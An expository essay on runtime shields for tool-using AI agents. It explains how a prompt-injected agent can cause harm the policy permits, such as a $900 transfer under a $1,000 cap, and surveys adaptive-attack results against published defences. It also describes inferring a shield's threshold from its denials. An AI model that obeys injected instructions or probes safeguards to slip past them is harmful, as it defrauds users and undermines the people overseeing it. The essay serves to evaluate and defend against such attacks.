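# Residual risk under a runtime shield: attackers who know the rules and stay within them

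## What a runtime shield does, and three ways it can fail

A runtime shield sits between an automated system and whatever the system acts on, and checks each proposed action against a set of rules before it takes effect. Researchers first designed shields for hardware and for controllers that learn by trial and error. More recently, developers have put them around AI agents, which send messages, move money and run code for their users. A shield can enforce its rules perfectly and still let an attacker succeed using only actions the rules allow. Whether the shield works is therefore a separate question from how much harm such an attacker can still do, and how an evaluator can find and measure that harm.

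### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A language model produces text. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, which are functions it calls to search the web, read a mailbox, run a script or make a payment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the agent's work as a loop in which it takes in information, plans, acts through a tool, looks at the result and adjusts. An agent's mistakes can be more serious than a chatbot's bad answer because the agent may already have acted on them, for example by sending an email.

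Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places instructions in a web page, document or email, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text as one sequence and cannot reliably tell which parts it should treat as instructions. Qi and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. A patch fixed that vulnerability, but the underlying confusion between data and instructions is common to applications built on language models.

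### Where the shield sits

Suppose the agent proposes to transfer $200 to a plumber. The shield receives the proposal, with payee and amount, before the bank does. It checks the proposal against the policy, the set of rules that determine what the agent may do next, given everything it has done so far. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, a theoretical paper on tool-using agents, Ray (2026) allows the shield three responses: let the action through, block it, or replace it with a different action. The shield has to respond before the action takes effect because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The result goes back to the agent, which then makes its next proposal. The trace is the sequence of actions the system actually carries out, with their arguments and results. Ray calls the shield a "gate"; others call it a guard, guardrail or reference monitor.

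Telling an agent the rules is simpler than enforcing them with a shield, but it stopped fewer attacks when *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches using its own shield's policy. The benchmark had 150 tasks, of which 100 were malicious. With no defence, attacks on an agent running GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 22% of the malicious tasks. That fell to 17% when the policy was written into the agent's prompt, and to 4% when software outside the model enforced it. With enforcement, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 86% to 75%.

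### Two lineages

The design draws on two bodies of research, which start from different assumptions about the system under the shield.

Computer security starts by assuming that some users are hostile. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) addressed the US Air Force's wish to have people with different security clearances share one machine. Anderson complained that designers at the time had presumed violations would be accidental, so their controls contained accidents and errors but could not withstand a malicious user. This work produced the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user or program to reach a file, a device or another resource. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a copy of a control from the US government's security catalogue, lists the requirements still in use, which are that the monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough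 for complete analysis and testing. The entry for *general reference monitor concept* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary covers the necessary and sufficient properties of "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". These are all properties of the mechanism, so a monitor can have all of them and still enforce a constraint that leaves out something important.

Shields in the narrower sense come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues wanted guarantees for hardware designs too complex to verify in full. In one of their examples, a shield enforces three rules on a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both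 have red for a moment before green passes from one to the other. The shield corrects the controller's output when it breaks a rule and otherwise leaves it alone. Bloem and colleagues call this minimum interference. They want it because the controller presumably does many useful things that nobody wrote into the rules, such as keeping traffic moving.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) extended shielding to controllers that learn. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the learner's chosen action if it is unsafe. It also blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state later. In the paper's example, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank through a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Water can enter at up to two litres a second while none leaves, so opening the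 valve can add six litres before it can be closed. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

That calculation needs a model of the tank, and the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the pipe delivered three litres a second, the same shield would allow an opening at 93 litres and the tank could overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues state that the shield need only work in environments that conform to the model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields whose model of the environment is learned.

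Bloem and colleagues write that they are "in good faith" that the design already obeys the rules, and want the shield for certainty. The shield corrects a forbidden output whatever produced it, so only behaviour outside the rules depends on this good faith. A hostile traffic controller could hold the farm road on red all day, emergencies or not, without breaking any of the three rules, and minimum interference would oblige the shield to leave the output as it is. Minimum interference is meant to preserve good behaviour that nobody specified, but it also preserves bad behaviour that the rules don't forbid, including that of an agent under prompt injection.

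### An assistant that sends email and money

Ray's running example is small enough to check by hand. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, one that sends an email to a given address and one that transfers an amount to a given payee. Its shield enforces three rules:

- The assistant never emails private data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- The transfers to any one payee on any one day never add up to more than a fixed cap.
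- Once the user revokes the assistant's access, it sends nothing further.

To enforce the cap, the shield keeps a daily total for each payee and takes the date from a trusted clock. If the cap is $1,000, for example, a payee who received $700 this morning can receive another $300 today, but the shield blocks a request for $400. To enforce revocation, the shield only has to keep a record of one event. The privacy rule is the only one of the three that requires interpretation, because a fallible judge, usually another model, has to decide from a text's meaning whether it contains private data.

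### Bypass, misjudgement and permitted harm

In a bypass, an attacker acts where the shield is absent. If the assistant could also run code, and that code could reach the bank directly, the cap would have no effect. Qin and colleagues name the usual openings: some agent frameworks hide side effects inside the servers that provide the tools, and some execute generated code outside the guard. The old requirement that a monitor always be invoked addresses this problem. Meeting it takes engineering rather than better rules, because rules can't stop an action that the shield never checks.

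Misjudgement occurs when an action passes through the shield and the policy forbids it, but the shield fails to recognise it as forbidden. For example, the judge behind the privacy rule might read a customer list and find no private data in it. A shield with a wrong model of its environment, like the one on the fast-filling tank, fails in the same way. Misjudgement accounts for most of the attacks AIRGuard missed on a second benchmark, which has 91 malicious cases. When the shielded agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, eight attacks succeeded, five of them because the guard did not recognise the decisive action as part of an attack. When it ran on GPT-5.3-codex, nine succeeded, six of them for the same reason.

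Permitted harm, the subject of what follows, needs no flaw in the shield at all. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay this month's invoices, and a document that it reads carries an attacker's text. The assistant proposes a transfer of $900 to an account that the attacker controls. The privacy rule has nothing to test, since no email is involved. The payee has received nothing today, so $900 is within the cap. The user has not revoked access. The shield lets the transfer through, as its policy requires, and the user has lost $900. (What an attacker could take in total by repeating this is a matter of arithmetic on the cap.)

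The shield could not distinguish this payment from a genuine first payment to a new plumber, which would also have an unfamiliar payee, a moderate amount, and a valid date. The user wanted only the payment to the plumber, but none of the three rules checks what the user wanted. Qin and colleagues make a similar point about email. A valid address, even one that appears in a document the agent had good reason to read, can still belong to someone who should not receive the message. They call the underlying error authority confusion, in which the agent treats text that merely suggests an action as sufficient reason to carry it out.

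The line between misjudgement and permitted harm depends on how the policy is worded. AIRGuard's governing rule is much broader than Ray's three. It counts an action as legitimate only if the task and the policy justify both its target and its effect. That rule forbids the $900 transfer, which Ray's rules permit, so a shield enforcing it has misjudged the transfer if it lets it through. A broad rule can forbid such harm, but whatever enforces the rule must then decide what the task justifies, and AIRGuard's remaining failures are concentrated in those decisions. Evaluators therefore have to settle the policy's wording before they classify failures, or two teams could classify the same theft differently.

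Misjudgement also matters to the study of permitted harm because the attacker faces the shield as it runs. A shield that overlooks some private data permits emails that its written policy forbids. Its permitted language, the set of all traces it lets through, is then larger than the set the policy describes, and an evaluator who works only from the policy document will miss the difference.

A more careful policy could have stopped the $900 transfer with a fourth rule restricting payments to a list of known payees. But that rule would also stop the first payment to every new plumber until somebody updated the list, which is a false block, a legitimate action that the shield stops. It would also still permit payments the user does not owe, as long as the payee is on the list. Rules of this kind are worth adding, but there is no obvious point at which the policy is complete. Bloem and colleagues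 enforced only a handful of critical properties because writing a complete specification can be as hard as building the system itself. They were working on hardware, where the designer at least knows what the device is for, whereas a general assistant takes on tasks that the people who wrote its policy never saw.

### Residual risk

NIST's glossary gives three definitions of *residual risk*, drawn from different official documents. The plainest is the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". The second is nearly identical but refers to controls and countermeasures. The third is broader and covers the risk left after "risk responses", which may include more than technical controls. The plainest definition is enough for an agent behind a shield, where residual risk is the risk that remains with the shield in place and running.

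The harmful set contains the traces that cause a harm the evaluator has named in advance, such as money reaching an account the user did not intend to pay. The permitted language contains the traces the shield lets through. The residual set is the overlap between the two, and it includes the $900 transfer.

Ray's standards for a good gate show why perfect enforcement can leave this set large. A gate is sound if the actions it lets through never break the policy, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a sequence of proposals that complies with the policy. A gate that meets both standards must let the $900 transfer through. Improving the shield by these standards removes violations of the policy as written and needless blocks, but it doesn't remove any harmful trace that the policy allows. If the user's bank raised the cap from $1,000 to $1 million,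 the shield would enforce the new cap just as reliably, and its record would still show no violations.

Much of the evidence on such attacks comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024 to test how well agents and their defences withstand prompt injection. It pairs ordinary user tasks with goals that an attacker tries to make the agent pursue. Ray draws on 97 of these tasks and 35 of these goals.

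Failed attacks on a benchmark are weak evidence that residual risk is low. Anderson made this point in 1972 about "tiger teams", groups that tested a system by trying to break into it. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, the system's security is still unknown. If a shield sets a cap of $1,000, an attack that tries to take $5,000 fails, but that failure is no evidence about an attack that tries to take $900.

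## What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker who asks for $900 rather than $5,000 either knows about the $1,000 cap or has guessed well. A test result therefore depends on both the shield and what the evaluator lets the attacker know.

A static attacker uses attacks written before the test, usually from a published collection that worked on earlier systems, and does not change them to suit the defence. An adaptive attacker designs the attack after learning how the defence works and revises it in response to feedback.

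### How much a static test can miss

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025; USENIX Security 2026) retested twelve published defences. The original papers had reported a near-zero attack success rate (the share of tested attack attempts or goals that succeed) for most of them. Some of the defences add wording to the model's prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, some filter its inputs or outputs, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly lacks. Nasr and colleagues tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model. They chose an adaptive attack for each defence, and the success rate rose above 90% for most of them.

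The tests of defences that protect agents used 80 cases from AgentDojo. They compared the benchmark's standard static attack with an automated search that could query the defended agent up to 800 times per case. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching change the prompt, the next four defences in the table are filters, and MELON relies on a secret.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, static attack | Gemini-2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, static attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
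|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The GPT-5 Mini columns are more worrying for an evaluator. The static attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so a developer who tested only with it could have added any filter at all and reported a perfect score. The adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended agent in 75% of cases.

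### Six things to settle

Two evaluators can both say they tested an attacker who "knows the defence" and yet have given that attacker very different knowledge and resources. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers with access to a model's internal workings, its output scores, or only its final output. Those levels suit defences built from neural networks. For a shield with written rules, the evaluator has to specify what the attacker knows about the rules, their thresholds and the shield's current state, what feedback the attacker gets from blocked actions, and how many attempts and how much time the attacker has.

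An attacker who knows the rules of Ray's assistant knows that none of them covers whether the user owes the money. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. They gave the attacker complete access to the agent, the defence and the prompts. Of the eight defences, three were detectors, four changed what the model reads, and one retrained the model. Half of the 100 test cases aimed to cause direct harm, such as an unauthorised payment, and half aimed to steal data.

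The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. With no defence, ordinary injections succeeded in 56% of cases on Vicuna and 9% on Llama. Most defences lowered those rates, one of them to 12% on Vicuna. Adaptive attacks raised the rate above 50% for every defence on both models.

Part of that rise comes from using a computer to optimise the attack text, which would help against an undefended agent too. To separate this from the effect of knowing the defence, Zhan and colleagues optimised text against an undefended agent and tried it on defended ones. One defence rewords incoming text before the agent reads it. On Llama, text prepared without that defence in mind succeeded in 8% of cases, compared with 54% for text prepared for it. For a filter that flags unnatural-looking text, the figures were 22% and 61%.

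An attacker can know a rule without knowing its threshold. Someone who knows that the assistant caps transfers, but not at what amount, must either request only small transfers or risk a denial that somebody may notice. If the attacker can keep proposing transfers and see the results, they can soon find a cap set in whole dollars. Each response shows whether the proposed amount is within the cap, and ten such responses are enough to single out one value among 1,024.

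The shield's state matters because the cap is a stateful policy, meaning its decisions depend on earlier actions and their results. An attacker who knows the cap but not how much the payee has already received that day could request too much. The attacker can easily avoid this by using a newly opened account, whose total is zero. If a single cap covered all the user's transfers, an outsider would find it harder to work out the total, although the agent may be able to look up the account's history.

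When the shield denies an action, the denial goes back to the agent, and whoever planted the malicious document may never see it. The agent may still respond by trying something else, so this feedback can change the attack even if the human attacker never learns of it. When testing filters, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker each filter's verdict and confidence score, which is more than a deployed shield needs to reveal.

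Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of feedback on an attacker's success. In their benchmark, one language model attacks another over up to 15 rounds. The attacking model sees its earlier attempts, the replies to them and the scorer's feedback, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of previous rounds. The defender has a job, such as reviewing expenses or running a smart home, and the attack succeeds if the defender's output contains something the task prohibits, such as approval of a particular claim. In a control experiment on three scenarios, attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 for attackers who also had 15 attempts but no history.

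The main experiment shows what extra attempts add. It had 945 contests over 21 scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacking and defending. If Jain and colleagues scored only the first round, attacks succeeded in 0.0% of contests against Opus, 0.0% against GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds the figures were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues have in the programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0%; the full text has the lower figures.)

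Pooled across the three defenders, the attack success rate rose from 0.3% after one round to 3.7% after three, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. It was still rising at fifteen rounds, a limit Jain and colleagues chose to fit their computing budget, so 11.4% is not a maximum. Nasr and colleagues allowed far more attempts but usually did not need them. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the median successful search took between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

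The value of an extra attempt also depends on whether the defender remembers earlier ones. In another control, giving the defending model a memory cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%, with 54 contests in each condition. A shield can count denials even though it is not a language model, so a test that resets the count after each attempt could make it look weaker than it is.

Time covers both preparation and the attack itself. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence works, rather than how much effort it takes to break. They would not call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat it in 24 hours. The length of the attack matters because the assistant's cap resets every day, so an attacker with a week can use it seven times.

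### The argument for granting full knowledge

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power. For this they cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published six principles for military ciphers in 1883. One of them, which Claude Shannon later shortened to "the enemy knows the system", is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy should be able to steal it without causing trouble. Only the key, which the users can change, has to stay secret.

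Applied to a shield, the argument goes like this:

1. Policies leak. Staff, contractors and suppliers read them, and some shields are open-source software.
2. People who never see the policy can infer much of it from what the shield blocks.
3. A policy stays in use after it has leaked, because rewriting it takes time and the defender may not know about the leak.
4. A test result that depends on the attacker's ignorance therefore stops being valid on a date that nobody can predict.

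It follows that the evaluator should grant the attacker the policy from the start.

Leaks are a particular danger when developers write the policy into the agent's prompt. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker tries to get internal instructions out of a customer-service assistant. This succeeded in only 3 of 45 contests against the three frontier models, but in 37 of 50 in a separate test on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model. A shield that runs outside the agent can keep its rules out of the prompt. The control experiment on feedback supports the claim that attackers can infer rules from denials, at least when the defender is a language model, and simple arithmetic supports it for a numerical cap. None of these studies measured how long real policies stay secret, so that is a matter of judgement.

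Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason to test a shield against an informed attacker, but it doesn't imply that the shield will do well. A cipher can withstand an enemy who knows the system because the search for the key is still too large to finish. A shield with fixed rules has no key, so once the attacker knows the policy and the state, the only protection left is what the policy forbids.

Some defences rely partly on secrecy. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. This works best against attackers who don't know about the second run. Secrecy gave some protection on Llama-3.3-70B, but Nasr and colleagues' search still succeeded in 76% of cases when it was given no information about MELON, compared with 95% when it was given full details of the paper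 and code.

The argument applies best to rules and thresholds, which may stay the same for months. The state changes with every transfer, so yesterday's totals are of little use today. An evaluator who assumes that the attacker already controls the agent should still assume that the attacker knows the state, because the agent made the transfers. The attacker's number of attempts and available time depend on the deployment, not on secrecy, so the evaluator has to find out how quickly the agent can act, how many denials the operator tolerates and how soon somebody reads the log.

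### A ceiling and a forecast

Real attackers usually know less than this. Most have no copy of the policy, and few could get the level of access to a commercial model that Zhan and colleagues assumed for their small open models. A risk estimate that assumes full knowledge would therefore be too high.

Some evidence supports this objection. Jain and colleagues saved 62 successful attack sequences and replayed them unchanged. The replays worked 67.2% of the time against the model that the sequence had originally beaten, but only 11.8% of the time against the other two models. An attacker who practises on one system and then attacks another, with no chance to adjust, can expect a much lower success rate than the headline figures for adaptive attacks.

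Assuming that the attacker knows all the rules overstates the risk only if the resulting ceiling on harm is read as a forecast. The ceiling is the most harm that an attacker with stated powers could do, and full knowledge is the right assumption for it. A bank choosing between a cap of $1,000 and one of $10,000 needs this ceiling. An insurer setting a premium needs a forecast of what attackers will probably do, which requires information about who they are, what they know and how often they try.

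Nasr and colleagues ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them which defences were in place. They beat every challenge, but on each of the six models protected by MELON, at most 2.4% of the submitted attacks succeeded.

Even 2.4% would be a poor forecast, because it depends so much on who entered and how hard they tried. When the agent ran on Gemini-2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded with no defence and 23.8% with PromptGuard. The filter probably didn't make the agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects the entrants and their effort.

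A search for attacks can only show that the ceiling is at least as high as the worst attack found. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the people, taken together, succeeded in all of them, so an evaluator who had run only the search would have set the ceiling too low. With fixed rules on actions, the evaluator can instead work out what is allowed from the rules themselves.

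### Recognising attacks and restricting actions

Most of the defences in these studies are designed to recognise an attack or help the model resist one. Their failures are good evidence that a determined attacker can get an agent to propose harmful actions, but don't measure how much harm those actions would do under a shield that enforces fixed rules.

Nasr and colleagues left out the defences most like such a shield. In "plan-then-execute" designs, such as CaMeL, the agent settles its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. They excluded these designs because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They thought such designs suit only a limited range of tasks and make the agent noticeably less useful, and that a fair test would use tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. They also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered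 less realistic. Zhan and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the agent's output called the attacker's tools, so a shield could not have blocked the call in their setup. The frontier models in Jain and colleagues' contests had no tools.

Suppose an attack gets Ray's assistant to propose whatever transfer the attacker wants 95% of the time. The shield blocks every proposal if the attacker asks for $5,000, but lets every first proposal through if the attacker asks for $900 to a new account. The success rate against the agent is 95% in both cases, so the user's loss depends entirely on the policy. The privacy rule is different because it relies on a judge, which is a kind of filter, and the poor record of filters under adaptive attack is a direct reason to doubt it.

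A benchmark's definition of success can also hide permitted harm. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, the attacker controls an invoice that a restocking assistant processes. The attack counts as successful only if the assistant orders more than 10,000 units of some item, so an order for 9,000 unwanted units would count as a failed attack. None of the 45 contests against the frontier models ended with an order above the threshold.

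## Which behaviours a shield can rule out, and why harmful ones remain

Let L be the permitted language and H the harmful set, so the residual set is L ∩ H. If L ∩ H is empty, even an attacker who chooses every proposal the agent makes cannot cause the named harm through the shield. If it contains at least one trace, that attacker can cause the harm whenever the tools return the results recorded in that trace. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) likewise asked whether a detector that raises an alarm at abnormal behaviour accepts as normal any trace that does the attacker's damage.

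The evaluator chooses H, while the policy and the way the shield enforces it determine L. How far a policy author can reduce the overlap between the two sets depends first on what kinds of rule a shield can enforce.

### Safety properties and bad prefixes

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it just before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties. These are rules that a trace breaks at a definite moment and cannot afterwards repair. The part of the trace up to that moment is called a bad prefix. The monitor is limited to such rules because it has a record of the steps so far, but no information about what the program will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

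Let P be the set of traces that comply with a rule. Traces may be infinitely long, because an agent's work has no fixed last step. P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning u such that every trace that begins with u is outside P.

The cap on the assistant's transfers is a safety property. The daily total only rises, so a transfer that takes it over the cap completes a bad prefix. The revocation rule is also a safety property, since nothing can undo an email sent after the user withdrew access.

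"Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property. However long someone has waited, access may still come at the next step, so no finite trace can show that the rule was broken. Schneider points out that adding a maximum waiting time makes it a safety property, because the rule is then broken as soon as the time runs out.

Rules about information flow fail for a deeper reason: a leak may not be visible in any single trace. Suppose the assistant has read its user's medical file, and then opens the calendar before the mailbox if the user has a certain illness, and the mailbox first if not. Either order is ordinary, but anyone who can observe it learns whether the user has the illness. Detecting the leak would require comparing what the assistant did with what it would have done with another file, and a trace records only what it did. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026)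 describe a shield for general-purpose agents and accept that a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of permitted calls.

This kind of harm doesn't fit into H either, because H is a set of individual traces. An evaluator who cares about it has to choose a stand-in, such as any externally visible action after the assistant opens the medical file. Schneider notes that monitors have the same difficulty, and that those meant to prevent information flow enforce a stricter rule instead. One of his examples forbids sending any message after reading a file, which stops the leak but also blocks many harmless messages.

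### The enforceability theorem

Ray extends this analysis to agents whose actions carry data, such as names and amounts, and cannot be undone. Ray calls a shield's enforcement of a policy effective if it is sound, meaning it never lets a violation through, and transparent, meaning it never interferes with a compliant sequence of proposals.

- Good(P) is the set of finite traces that contain no bad prefix of P.
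- Π is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts that the shield can look up, such as whether a message contains private data. The theorem assumes that the answers are always correct, which is why Ray calls it an oracle characterisation.
- RA[T; Π] is the class of trace sets that a certain kind of machine can recognise. The machine has a fixed set of internal states, a few slots for storing data, and counters, including one for each payee or other key. It decides what to do using the tests in T, such as "is this total at most $1,000?", and the facts in Π.

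For any policy P that permits at least one trace, the theorem is:

**A deterministic shield built as such a machine can enforce P effectively ⇔ P is a safety property and Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].**

The shield can enforce a rule if and only if every trace that breaks the rule does so at a definite moment, and the shield can recognise that moment using its own memory, tests and facts.

If a machine recognises the good traces, the shield can run it alongside the agent and block any action that would turn a good trace into a bad one. The shield then stops every violation and never blocks a compliant agent.

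For the other direction, suppose that P is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace x has no bad prefix, so every finite prefix of x is also a prefix of some permitted trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. At each step, the history plus the proposed action can still be extended to a permitted trace, so transparency requires the shield to allow the action. The shield therefore allows all of x and is not sound. The second condition holds because running an effective shield on a finite trace and checking whether it ever intervenes gives a recogniser for Good(P).

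For an effective shield, therefore, L = Good(P), and the residual set is Good(P) ∩ H. Ray also shows that making random decisions, or replacing actions instead of blocking them, does not let a shield enforce any more policies.

Ray's counterexample is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. A payment breaks this rule only if the confirmation never arrives, and no finite wait can establish that. The shield has to allow a payment the agent proposes, because payment followed by confirmation is a compliant trace, and the money is then gone even if the confirmation never comes.

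A monitor that can hold actions back avoids this problem. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analysed edit automata, which can suppress an action and insert it later. An edit automaton keeps the payment in a buffer and sends it only when the confirmation arrives. Ligatti and his co-authors proved that such monitors can enforce every reasonable safety property and some non-safety properties, so the shields in Ray's theorem are strictly weaker.

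The extra power depends on the shield being able to delay the action. An agent that needs the bank's reply before it can do anything else would stall while its payment sat in the buffer. Delay also does little against a hijacked agent that can issue the confirmation itself, because the attacker can have it propose both the payment and the confirmation. The confirmation therefore has to come from someone the attacker does not control.

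Without a buffer, a policy author can write a similar rule that is a safety property, such as "no second payment until the first has its confirmation". A shield can enforce this rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at a time. A one-hour deadline for the confirmation would also be a safety property, but the shield could not enforce it after letting the payment through, because it cannot stop time from passing.

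Ray shows that no algorithm can always tell, before a policy is used, whether it would ever block anything if the policy may use two counters that go down as well as up and may test them for zero. An algorithm can always tell if counters only rise, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and separate rules don't refer to each other. The memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy. The assistant's cap and revocation rules meet these conditions.

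Most harms an evaluator would name happen at a definite moment. The user loses $900 when the transfer goes through, so "never pay an account the user did not intend to pay" is a safety property. The assistant's shield still can't enforce it, because the theorem also requires the shield to recognise a violation and assumes that somebody has specified P. Harmful traces can therefore stay in L for three reasons. The policy language may be unable to express the difference between a harmful trace and a legitimate one, the shield may be unable to observe the fact that separates them, or the user may never have specified which one they wanted.

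### Policy languages that are too coarse

A stateless policy allows or blocks each action based on that action alone, unlike a stateful one such as the daily cap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that a stateless policy cannot handle. An email to an outside address may be harmless if its text draws only on a public document, but a leak if it draws on both a sensitive file and an untrusted document. The paper's shield records which earlier events may have influenced each action, so a rule can forbid the email only in the second case.

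An agent can also cause harm by skipping a step. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent processed video from a car's dashboard camera. One step estimated how the camera was moving, and a later step used the estimate to pick out moving objects. A rule required the agent to validate the estimate before anything used it, but the agent didn't. The final output passed its format check, and every call was permissible on its own, so a shield that judged calls one at a time would not have blocked any of them.

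Tiffany and colleagues use the example task "refund the person who sent me money last week". Their shield has a language model write a new policy for each task, using only the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. A fixed policy would have to either allow payments at all times, even when the user only wants a summary of the inbox, or forbid them and make refunds impossible. But even a policy written only for the refund can be no more precise than the policy language allows.

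Suppose six people each sent the user money last week, in the amounts $40, $60, $85, $120, $150 and $400, and the user intends to refund the $85. The attacker controls the agent and can make one transfer, in whole dollars.

A tool allowlist specifies which tools the agent may use, in this case one that lists transactions and one that sends money. It allows the agent to send any amount up to the balance to any account the bank can reach.

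Argument limits restrict what the agent may put into each call. The author has to set them before anyone has looked at the transactions, so the limits cannot specify the right person or amount. They might, for example, allow transfers only to the user's 50 saved payees, with a maximum of $500. In whole dollars, that permits 50 × 500 = 25,000 transfers. At most one of these is the correct refund, and none is if the person owed the money is not a saved payee.

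The stateful policy that Tiffany and colleagues propose requires the agent to list the transactions first, then allows a payment only if the sender and amount appear in the past week's transactions. The wording does not specify whether the amount must be one that the same sender paid. A shield that checks sender and amount separately admits 6 × 6 = 36 transfers, of which 35 are wrong, while one that checks them as a pair admits six, of which five are wrong.

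| Policy for the refund | Transfers admitted | Wrong refunds admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist | Any account, any amount up to the balance | No useful limit |
| Argument limits: 50 saved payees, at most $500 | 25,000 | 24,999 |
| Stateful, sender and amount checked separately | 36 | 35 |
| Stateful, sender and amount checked as a pair | 6 | 5 |

Pairing the checks matters more than the fall from 35 to 5 suggests, because with separate checks the person who sent $40 could receive $400. Paired checks prevent anyone from receiving more than they sent, but the user still loses money if the sender owed the payment, as with rent.

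A stateful policy can also enforce the limit of one transfer by allowing only one payment after the transactions are listed. An allowlist that permits a payment permits it every time, so the wrong refunds could continue until the account was empty.

### Facts outside the shield's view

Now suppose that the user asks the agent to refund "the buyer who returned the faulty lamp", who is one of the six senders. The rule is easy to state, but a list of transactions doesn't show who returned a lamp, so a shield that has only the list still admits the same five wrong refunds. If the shield also had a trusted record of returned goods, it could look up the buyer and admit only that buyer's refund. A more expressive policy language would not help, because the list would still not identify the buyer.

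Ray built an experiment around one such missing fact, the source of an instruction. Ray took the decisive call from each of 123 AgentDojo tasks and made two versions with byte-identical actions and instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, who has authority to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output, which has none. Anything that examines only the action must treat the two versions alike, so it can do no better than chance at picking out the unauthorised one.

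Ray then gave language models the surrounding context, including where the instruction came from, and asked them to score the risk of each version. Counting ties as half, a model with 7 billion parameters scored the unauthorised version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, compared with 56.1% for a model with 3 billion and 50% for one with half a billion. Knowing the instruction's source made it possible to tell the versions apart, but only the largest model did so well, and even it was not perfect. Real traces are also messier than these pairs, which differ in only one respect.

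A shield lacks some facts because the relevant behaviour happens inside a tool. Li and colleagues state that their shield cannot inspect computation inside an opaque script, because that computation never appears as a tool call. Tiffany and colleagues make a related point about tools that run arbitrary code. The argument of such a tool is a whole program, and simple checks on arguments cannot establish what it will do. A payment tool is easier to check because its arguments, a recipient and an amount, show its effect. Replacing a code-running tool with several narrow ones therefore gives the shield more to check, even if the rules stay the same.

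### Intentions nobody stated

In the original refund task, the shield can have a perfect record of the week's payments and still allow five wrong refunds. The user wrote "the person" as though only one had sent money, but six had, and neither the request nor the bank's records show which one the user meant.

Tiffany and colleagues describe the same problem when a user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox holds messages from two different Bobs. Their shield permits a reply to either. If an attacker wrote one of the messages, a hijacked agent can answer the attacker and stay within the policy. A broader request, such as "handle my inbox", produces a policy that permits even more.

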